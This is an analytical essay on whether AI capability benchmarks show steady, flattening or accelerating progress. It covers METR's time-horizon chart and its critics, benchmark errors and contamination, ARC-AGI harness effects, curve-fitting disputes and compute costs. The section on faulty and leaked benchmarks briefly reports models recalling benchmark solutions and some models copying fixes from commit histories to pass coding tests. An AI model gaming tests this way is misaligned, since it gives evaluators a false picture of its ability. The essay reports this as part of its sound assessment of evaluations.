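*The AI Progress Paradox*, a Second Thoughts essay from when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that AI's successes up to then, from handwriting recognition to the bar exam, were one achievement repeated. It compares them to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which leads nobody to ask whether she will soon win the Tour de France. Its reason is that all of the successes were on tasks a new employee could do in the first five minutes on the job, and none needed long work with revisions.

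METR's time horizons show that models have since got past the limit on length, so a limit shared by all the tests of one period was not a lasting limit of the models. Tests still typically lack context, including METR's, whose tasks are meant for people new to a project.

The analogy is weakest on breadth, because AlphaGo played one game, whereas a single language model can now do research mathematics, fix software and solve chess puzzles. A tennis champion who also won at cycling and swimming would probably be good at basketball too. The sceptics' case therefore depends on how different the tests are from one another.

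### The critics of METR's chart

METR's chart is much narrower than the index, and it has drawn the sharpest criticism. In 2025 Marcus and Davis called its vertical axis arbitrary, because the time a task takes depends on countless details. For example, counting the words in a text takes longer if the text is longer. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, so it is unclear where songwriting should go on the chart. Marcus and Davis suspected that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of simple tasks on which GPT-4 would score 50%, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes. That fortyfold difference equals about three years of progress if task length doubles every seven months.

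METR has found that time horizons differ greatly between real kinds of work. According to METR (2026), a list of the method's limitations by one of the original paper's main authors, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for computer work that depends on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen is only about two minutes. Even within programming, the time a job takes a person can be a poor guide to whether a model can do it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and success rate, and the METR author still doesn't know why.

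These results rule out any general claim about "the length of tasks AI can do". They are less of a problem for the claim that horizons grow exponentially. If horizons for visual computer work are 40 to 100 times shorter but also double every seven months, that work follows the same trend as software work, three to four years behind.

Marcus returned to the chart in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range and some commentators declared the chart broken. He pointed out that the model had run out of tasks only at the 50% level, and that there was still plenty of room at 80% and more at 95%. In his view the main weakness of generative AI is unreliability, which a 50% pass mark does not account for.

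METR agrees that a five-hour horizon does not mean people can hand over five-hour tasks to an AI. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work automated, since the remaining failures are probably more complicated and take people longer to fix. But measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite had in January 2026.

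Marcus accepts that the 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% one. This supports the trend less than two independent measurements would, because METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve.

In his January 2026 essay *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin rejects the chart altogether. He mainly criticizes the human times behind it. METR found its testers mostly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful timings per task. It also paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so slow workers earned more.

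The bonuses weaken the point about pay. One paid the fastest successful tester the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task. Suppose the rate was $80 and the average time four hours. Finishing an hour sooner would cost a tester $80 in wages but give a chance at a $320 bonus, so hurrying paid off if it raised the chance of winning the bonus by more than 25 percentage points. An increase that large is quite possible with only three or so competitors. A tester who could start another paid task straight away would lose no wages by finishing early.

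Witkin has better evidence from METR's own appendix. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten. Since METR's own engineers were also 5 to 18 times faster on their own code, an expert who knew the project would very likely need much less time than the chart implies. METR concedes that top engineers would be faster. But some of its other choices make tasks look shorter. It leaves out failed attempts, and it uses the geometric mean of the times, when an ordinary average would have made them about 25% longer.

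Witkin's other complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and here he quotes METR against itself. The original paper by Kwa and colleagues lists ways in which its tasks are easier than real work:

- A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement.
- No other people or AI agents are involved.
- Resources are rarely limited.
- A single mistake is seldom fatal.
- Nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it.

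Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. That would have been more cautious, but the result covers only models from early 2025 and earlier, when the best had a horizon of about an hour. It also doesn't measure how fast models improved, so we can't use it to judge whether progress on messy tasks is slower.

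In its reply on realism, METR concedes that it would be hard to build a computer-scored test that does not overstate real-world performance at all. Companies train heavily on tasks that a computer can score, so such a test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

### Whether the trend survives the criticism

Defenders of the chart often answer Witkin that errors in the human task times would shift the whole line without changing its slope. Witkin replies that the errors are probably unequal. An expert can't be much faster than anyone else on a ten-second task, but may be many times faster on a ten-hour one. More accurate human times would therefore reduce the estimates for long tasks most, and AI would appear to improve more slowly.

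METR answers that its tasks cover such a wide range, with the longest about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, that even an error of this kind would not change the doubling time much. As a rough check, suppose the human times are right for the shortest tasks and increasingly too long after that, until they are five times too long for the longest. The true range is then 11 doublings instead of 13.3, and a doubling time of seven months becomes about eight and a half. If the longest times are 18 times too long, it becomes just over ten months.

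Correcting the doubling time from seven months to ten would cut yearly growth from a factor of 3.3 to about 2.3 and delay distant milestones by years, but growth would still be exponential. The apparent acceleration in 2025 is less certain because, as METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out, the times for the long tasks are mostly estimates.

Leaked answers could also change the slope of METR's trend line. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models in 2025, and that the topics of all 14 were public. A company could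 train for them without intending to. If those 14 tasks alone had determined the horizon, solving nine instead of seven would have roughly doubled it. METR's curve also uses the other tasks, so the real effect would be smaller.

Contamination makes the slope too steep only if newer models gain more from it than older ones did. That is plausible, since companies have put increasing effort into training on code, but neither critique measures the difference.

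Witkin draws a much stronger conclusion than these numbers support. In the comments at Transformer, a reader suggested asking how far the chart should change people's minds. Witkin replied that it shouldn't change them at all, because the noise hid everything except the fact that AI is getting better at software engineering. But even allowing for the largest error he cites, horizons still more than double each year. His criticism does far more to weaken claims about a single model, such as the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 can do half of the tasks that take "humans" five hours.

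### How twenty benchmarks can be worth three

The reader at Transformer also pointed out that METR had found similar trends in other fields. Witkin objected that many of those tests relied on guessed task times, that the tasks were just as artificial, and that AI companies were training for all of them. Agreement between the tests is weak evidence if they share the same errors.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If n measurements have errors with an average correlation of ρ between them, their average is only as precise as that of

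n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. The guess that twenty benchmarks with the same trend carry about as much evidence as three corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

| Benchmarks | Equivalent number of independent benchmarks at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3.0 |
| 59 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |

Even with a modest correlation of 0.3, going from 20 benchmarks to the 59 in the ECI would add almost nothing, and no number of similar benchmarks could be worth more than 3.33 independent ones. Nobody has measured the true correlation, so the table shows only how quickly the benefit of adding tests can run out.

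Even this calculation favors the benchmarks, because it covers only errors that vary around zero. If every benchmark overstated yearly progress by a quarter because all of them leave out messy work, the average would also be a quarter too high. Since the benchmarks would all show the same rate of progress, the error could not be detected from their scores.

Benchmarks may share a bias because of how developers choose tasks. METR admits that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Scores on such tests will almost always start low and then rise quickly. Twenty of these tests would suggest rapid progress on everything, even though nobody had tested models on the tasks that seemed hopelessly out of reach.

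In factor analyses of benchmark scores, a single dimension accounts for between 75% and 95% of the differences between models. This shows that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but not why. If researchers tested many Go programs on small, medium and full-sized boards, one dimension would also explain nearly all the variation, and it would be skill at Go rather than general ability. A knack for exam-style questions, or training on tasks that a computer can score, would add to the common factor in benchmark scores just as general intelligence would.

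A better check is whether the common factor predicts results on a different type of test. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores, which came largely from short questions in mathematics, science and reasoning, explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons. A Go rating could not predict results on such different tasks, so the index does measure something broader than skill at one kind of exam. However, METR's tasks are also well specified and automatically scored, so the check does not cover the part of human work that the critics care about most. The much shorter horizons for visual computer work suggest that the common factor can hide large gaps in a model's abilities.

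Sceptics also use combined scores when it suits their argument. In May 2026 Marcus argued against panicking about METR's chart by citing the ECI, a "broader measure" on which Mythos was not far off the existing trend.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Quite apart from what benchmarks leave out, many contain mistakes. Three audits in 2026 found far more than most users had expected.

| Benchmark | Problems examined | Share with serious faults |
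|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | at least 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 27.4% or 34.1%, depending on the reviewers |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 42% |

SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from open-source software. A model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. Three experts checked every problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the tests reject correct work. One problem's tests require a function name that the bug report never mentions. Another problem's tests check three fixes, although the description asks for only one.

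The faulty problems in the audited group make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This apparent slowdown in AI progress was at least partly due to a shortage of problems that a model could fairly solve.

The same audit found an error in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, which added six percentage points to its score. While working on one of them, the model recalled a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. For one problem, Gemini needed only the identification number to do this.

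OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that around 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of software engineers found 249. Scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but not all of that rise can be real progress. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, yet a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. At least 56 of those passes must therefore have come from broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

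Tests that let incomplete fixes through probably account for some of them, and cheating may account for others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

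FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, which protects against leaks but means fewer people can find mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected set in June, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed. Scores rose but model rankings stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short summary of Epoch's announcements.

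Mistakes of this kind most weaken claims about score levels and about the shape of a curve near the top. If a third of a test's answers are wrong, weak models' scores barely change, while the best models' scores appear to stall. Leaks have the opposite effect and raise scores. The two do not reliably cancel, and a combined index can correct only the faults that someone has found. But these faults are much too small to explain a rise from almost nothing to most of a test. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved under 3% of SWE-bench Verified, and even if six points of a score near 80% came from leaks, nearly all of the gain would remain.

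### The ARC-AGI puzzles

For years the sceptics' favourite evidence was the ARC-AGI series, puzzles that most people find easy and AI models found very hard. A person sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, then applies the rule to a new grid. Factual knowledge helps little. By the spring of 2025 models had come close to solving the original version, but leading models scored below 5% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. Sceptics took this as a clear sign that the earlier success had been a narrow skill and that models still could not deal with something new.

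The best score on ARC-AGI-2 has since reached 96%, so the weakness it revealed was real but temporary. Some sceptics had said in advance that a high score would show only a small step towards general intelligence, so the result does not refute them. But it does make the low scores of 2025 look like much weaker evidence than they seemed. The designers made the new puzzles because models could solve the old ones, so poor early results were almost guaranteed.

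ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

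TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with the setting at maximum. This is a problem for the view that a benchmark score is a property of a model. It also fits Marcus's argument that much recent progress comes from the tools and software around models.

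But the harness can't be the whole explanation. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar change for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, and tripling that gives only about 23%. Unless OpenAI's own starting score was much higher, most of the rise to 99.9% came from the newer model. The comparison is cleaner within the Standard harness, where the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models.

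Which harness is fairer depends on the question. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that discards a model's earlier thinking understates what it can do in normal use. For comparing companies or tracking a trend over time, keeping the conditions the same matters more. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% in one harness with Sol's 7.8% in the other. A combined index can have the same problem. When Epoch has several results for a model on one benchmark, it uses the best one, so an improvement in the surrounding software can look like an improvement in the model.

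The result is still hard to reconcile with the comparison to Go ratings. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and that it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down in its own shorthand. AlphaGo could not have played a game it had not trained for. But small games with a clear goal are much closer to Go than to running a project, which includes deciding what the goal should be.

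## Is the trend steady, flattening or speeding up?

Even people who trust the tests disagree about the trend. Some think growth will soon level off, some expect it to continue at a constant rate, and some think the rate is rising.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a good interval scale for AI capability itself. "Steady" therefore means only that METR's time horizon keeps the same doubling time, or that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by the same number of points each year.

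### A forecast that growth would flatten

METR's own data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential, according to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from early February. It uses the original-suite horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The simplest curve in the preprint is

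h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set how steeply the curve rises and when.

An S-curve is steepest at its *inflection point*, where it has reached half its ceiling. The fit puts that point at 6 June 2025. The best models around then had horizons of 95 to 110 minutes on the original suite, which implies a ceiling between three and four hours.

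Ge and colleagues also tried a model with two parts, because they think the spread of reasoning models hid a slowdown in everything else:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is what reasoning training adds, which is zero for models without it. The two parts multiply because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. Ge and colleagues tried S-curves, exponentials and flexible splines for b and r. They scored every curve by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between fitted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

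| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curves fit best by a wide margin, but the bottom row looks suspicious. The two-part exponential turns into METR's exponential when γ₂ is set close to zero, so it should fit at least as well, yet its error is eight times that of METR's exponential.

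The simple S-curve had a large advantage because it was the only one fitted to minimise the error in the table. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, and METR fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons.

Measuring errors in minutes also makes the early models almost irrelevant, so the table mostly shows which curve best matches the last few models. Being off by 10% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 300 to the total squared error, while predicting zero for GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29.

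Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous, because their two-part models have more parameters and they score every curve on the data used to fit it. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they ask readers to judge the curves by how well each predicts the performance of later AI models.

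Later models soon exceeded the simple S-curve. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the preprint, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the lower end of the model's 95% interval at 5.3 hours, which is also above the curve's ceiling. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to about five or six hours, half of Opus 4.6's estimate.

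The two-part S-curve is harder to rule out. It stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. If horizons had doubled every seven months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they would have been about six hours by July. In this forecast, reasoning reaches half its ceiling in June, so if base models had nearly stopped improving by July, the remaining gains from reasoning could at most double the horizon, to about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached that level in February, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. This forecast was probably too low as well, but these horizons are near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

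### Why early data say little about the ceiling

Growth may still have a ceiling even though one S-curve failed, because an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would fit both the same data and the newer models' results.

Suppose E is the value that an exponential would have reached and K is the ceiling. The matching S-curve is

h = E / (1 + E / K).

While E is small compared with K, the two curves are almost identical. The table starts from an exponential value of 12 hours, with a doubling time of four months.

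| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 800 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 11.8 hours | 10.7 hours |
| 4 | 24 hours | 23 hours | 19 hours |
| 8 | 48 hours | 45 hours | 32 hours |
| 12 | 96 hours | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 16 | 192 hours | 155 hours | 66 hours |

At the start, an eightfold difference in the ceiling changes the horizon by about 10%. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of more than 12, so a single measurement could not distinguish the three columns even a year later. A series of measurements would do better, but small errors would still change the estimated ceiling a lot.

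This has already happened with METR's data. Kwa and colleagues fitted a sigmoid in the original paper and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues added models from the rest of 2025, measured errors differently and found an inflection point in the past. METR now explains on its results page that it does not use a logistic curve because, with data only from the left side of the curve, small differences can produce very different ceilings.

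### Alexander's reply and the next S-curve

The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the preprint in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects when people use this fact to predict that growth will flatten now. As other examples of this mistake, he cites repeated forecasts by the United Nations that falling birth rates would level off, and by the World Energy Outlook that the growth of solar power would stop. Both trends continued for years.

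In Alexander's view, the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists do. For a process that nobody understands, he recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is A years old, one version of the rule is

P(it ends within s years) = s / (A + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote. Under the rule, it had an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two.

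The weakness of this estimate is that it depends on when the trend started. If the present trend began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, it was only about 20 months old, and the chance of it ending within two years rises to 55%. Lindy's law therefore cannot settle the dispute with Ge and colleagues, who think reasoning is a separate S-curve with its own beginning and end.

Many people who expect growth to continue agree that each technique follows an S-curve, but they think a new technique will take over whenever an old one flattens. However, nothing guarantees that the next one will arrive on time. Ge and colleagues likewise point out that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but that exponential growth would end if they stopped.

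The preprint also contains a theorem about what happens when no new techniques arrive. It multiplies k S-curves of equal steepness, with inflection points at regular intervals. On a log scale, the slope of the product is

σ(α − x) + σ(2α − x) + … + σ(kα − x),

where x is time and α is the interval between inflection points. Each term is close to 1 before its S-curve flattens and close to 0 afterwards. With three S-curves, the slope falls from about 3 to 2, then to 1 and finally to 0. Growth driven by a fixed set of techniques should therefore slow in stages, and its doubling time should lengthen well before the plateau. METR's doubling times have instead become shorter since 2024. That fits a new technique arriving, but it does not show how long the technique will last.

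### Three older technologies

Some trends in computing have lasted, and one stopped abruptly. The chess figures below combine ratings from different groups of players and are approximate.

| Trend | Period of steady growth | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 2,300 in 1971 to 57 billion in 2021, doubling about every two years | growth has continued |
| Processor clock speed | 60 MHz in 1993 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, doubling about every two years | 6.2 GHz in 2024 |
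| Chess programs' Elo rating | about 1,500 in 1967 to about 2,800 in 1997, or 43 points a year | far above any human player |

Moore's law, which describes the growth in transistor numbers, supports Alexander. Gordon Moore based his 1965 forecast on only about six years of data, and growth continued for more than half a century. But he first expected the number to double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Over a decade, doubling every year gives 1,000-fold growth, while doubling every two years gives 32-fold, so a forecast can be badly wrong even if the trend it is based on continues.

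Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, supports the objection. It had been rising since the first microprocessors of 1971, so in 2004 Lindy's law would have put the chance of the rise ending within two years at about 6%. The rise ended almost at once. Faster chips had become too hot, because engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough as transistors shrank. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz processor that year, and speeds have not doubled since. Computers kept improving because chip makers put several processors on each chip instead. An engineer who understood the heat problem could have predicted the limit, which fits Alexander's advice to study the process first.

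Chess programs improved during two long slumps in AI funding, often called "AI winters", in the late 1970s and from the late 1980s. The slumps barely show in the ratings, partly because computers kept getting faster. After clock speeds stalled, programmers made further gains with better search methods, more processors and eventually neural networks.

Many techniques could sustain Moore's law and the rise in chess ratings, while clock speed depended on one physical relationship. METR's time horizon is more like a chess rating, because any method that completes the task counts. This is only a weak reason to expect new techniques to extend the trend. The airspeed record also allows different kinds of engine, and several generations of them raised it to about 3,500 km/h. It then stopped rising because, as Alexander notes, nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster.

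### The evidence for a faster pace

The most careful test for acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves, from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest), which reaches infinity on a definite date.

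Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted the results of new models. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the results of models from the following months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. Its main test was the average error over the next six months. This is much fairer than scoring a curve on the data used to fit it, because an extra parameter that only fits noise will usually make predictions worse.

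Epoch found that progress sped up on three of the four measures, compared with a single straight line fitted to the data since 2023. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact rate.

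Those curves are similar over the recent past. But two straight lines mean the pace changed once, around the end of 2024, and has been steady since, whereas a hyperbola means the pace will keep rising. METR found that an exponential fitted its horizons much better than a hyperbola, but it used models released up to March 2025, when few reasoning models existed.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies may not have trained for. It also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

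### How the starting date changes the doubling time

METR's doubling times show a similar pattern, but they vary widely with the period they cover. The table gives METR's January 2026 estimates, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models released since | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
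| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The TH1.1 figure for the trend since 2019 combines results from both suites. After the March 2026 correction to METR's curve fitting, the estimated doubling time since 2023 became 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Moving the starting date from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by about half, while changing the tasks shortens it by about a fifth. A doubling time of 197 days means growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, 131 days a factor of 7, and 89 days a factor of 17.

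A recent starting date is better if the pace has really changed, because older models then have little to do with the current trend. But a short period contains fewer models, and a single jump can dominate it. Suppose horizons double every seven months throughout, except for one sudden fourfold jump in the middle of a two-year period. A least-squares line through evenly spaced models would rise each month by

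1/7 + 1.5 × 2/24 ≈ 0.27 doublings,

where 2 is the size of the jump in doublings and 24 is the length of the period in months. The apparent doubling time would be 3.7 months, even though horizons never grew that fast before or after the jump.

Ryan Greenblatt suspected in 2025 that the whole speed-up might be a jump of this kind, caused by o3. Measuring the pace after the jump can test this. The next table gives that pace from each of three starting models to Opus 4.6, all measured on TH1.1.

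| Starting model | Doubling time if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours | Doubling time if it is 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.2 months | 4.7 months |
| o3, April 2025 | 3.8 months | 6.9 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |

METR's best estimates imply that time horizons kept doubling every three to four months after o3. But if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time had returned to the earlier seven months, and Greenblatt's suspicion would be right. That is unlikely, but the estimates for o3 and Opus 4.6 are too noisy to rule it out.

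Part of the speed-up could also come from METR's tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be about equally hard for AI. The best models' horizons passed through that range in 2024, so the horizons could have grown unusually fast without any extra gain in ability. This can't explain the later growth, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes. It also can't explain why the ECI sped up at about the same time, because most of its data aren't based on how long tasks take people.

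Since that change of pace, the ECI has risen steadily. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it gained just under 16 points a year, slightly more than Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. These differences are too small to show a second acceleration.

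The trend may look different once unreleased models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks that explanation fails when internal models are counted, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did find faster progress inside the company.

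The public evidence best fits a single change of pace in 2024, followed by fairly steady growth. There is no good sign of flattening yet, although an S-curve with a high ceiling would look the same so far.

### When models might reach a working month

From Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month of 167 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8.

| Doubling time | Time needed | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours |
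|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 27 months | April 2028 |

The fastest and slowest dates are 15 months apart, although all three doubling times come from METR's measurements. The wide uncertainty in the starting value has a smaller effect. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, models would need another 1.2 doublings, which would add about three and a half months at the fastest pace and eight at the slowest.

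All three dates assume that growth does not flatten first. If it levelled off at 100 hours, models would never reach a working month, however short the doubling time.

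## What drives the trend, and how long the drivers can last

Whether and when growth flattens depends on what drives it. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of about 17 weeks, but they warned that the calculation ignores the trend's drivers, which could slow. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in 2004 because their drivers slowed.

AI models improve mainly because developers use more computing power (*compute*) and because better algorithms and data make that compute more effective. Developers use compute to train models, run experiments and run the finished models (*inference*).

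### More compute and better algorithms

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that, over seven years, AI models had come to have about 4,000 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) per task. The compute for a task is roughly proportional to the product of these two numbers, so it may have grown up to 400-million-fold, or about 17-fold a year. That is an upper estimate, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Over the same period, METR's time horizon grew less than 10,000-fold.

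Developers could afford this only because computing became cheaper and algorithms improved. Better algorithms need less compute to reach a given level of ability, and *algorithmic efficiency* measures that reduction. If the compute needed falls to a third in a year, efficiency has tripled.

Nobody can read efficiency directly off a chart of progress, because compute rises at the same time. One way to separate them is to ask how much progress the extra compute should have produced and credit the rest to algorithms:

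yearly efficiency gain = 10^(a / b) / g,

where a is the number of index points gained in a year, b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and g is the yearly growth factor of compute. Suppose that the index rises 14 points a year and compute grows fourfold.

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| 12 | 3.7-fold |
| 9 | 9-fold |
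| 6 | 54-fold |

Halving one uncertain number raises the estimate nearly fifteenfold, so careful researchers can reach very different answers from the same trend. The answer also depends on what they count, because a small model trained on a large model's answers looks extremely efficient if the calculation leaves out the large one. Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency growth is higher than earlier ones, though they consider it broadly consistent with them.

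*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute and data. A shortage of chips could slow progress on algorithms too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas by training models.

### The boost from reinforcement learning

Epoch AI linked the faster pace since 2024 to reasoning models. Developers train these models with a lot of reinforcement learning, and the models use far more compute to answer questions.

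Spending on reinforcement learning could grow unusually fast at first because it started as a small part of the training budget. If it starts at 1% of the budget and grows twentyfold a year while the whole budget grows fourfold, its share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two. At that rate it would reach 100% before the end of the third year, after which spending on reinforcement learning could grow no faster than the budget.

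*METR Time Horizons* bases a forecast on this limit. It estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute. Public data show no sign of this yet, since growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index had not slowed by September 2026, but the forecast still has a year to run.

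Ord is more pessimistic about reinforcement learning. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces his essays on the subject, he finds that reinforcement learning scales much worse than inference or *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He also attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to using more compute each time a model runs. A company has to pay for that extra compute with every task, whereas it pays for better training only once.

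### Are longer tasks becoming too expensive?

If models complete longer tasks partly because more money is spent running them, METR's chart could show what is possible without showing what is affordable. To compare models' costs with human wages, Ord calculated an hourly rate by dividing the cost of running a model on a task by the time the task takes a person. He took the costs from a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5.

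| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

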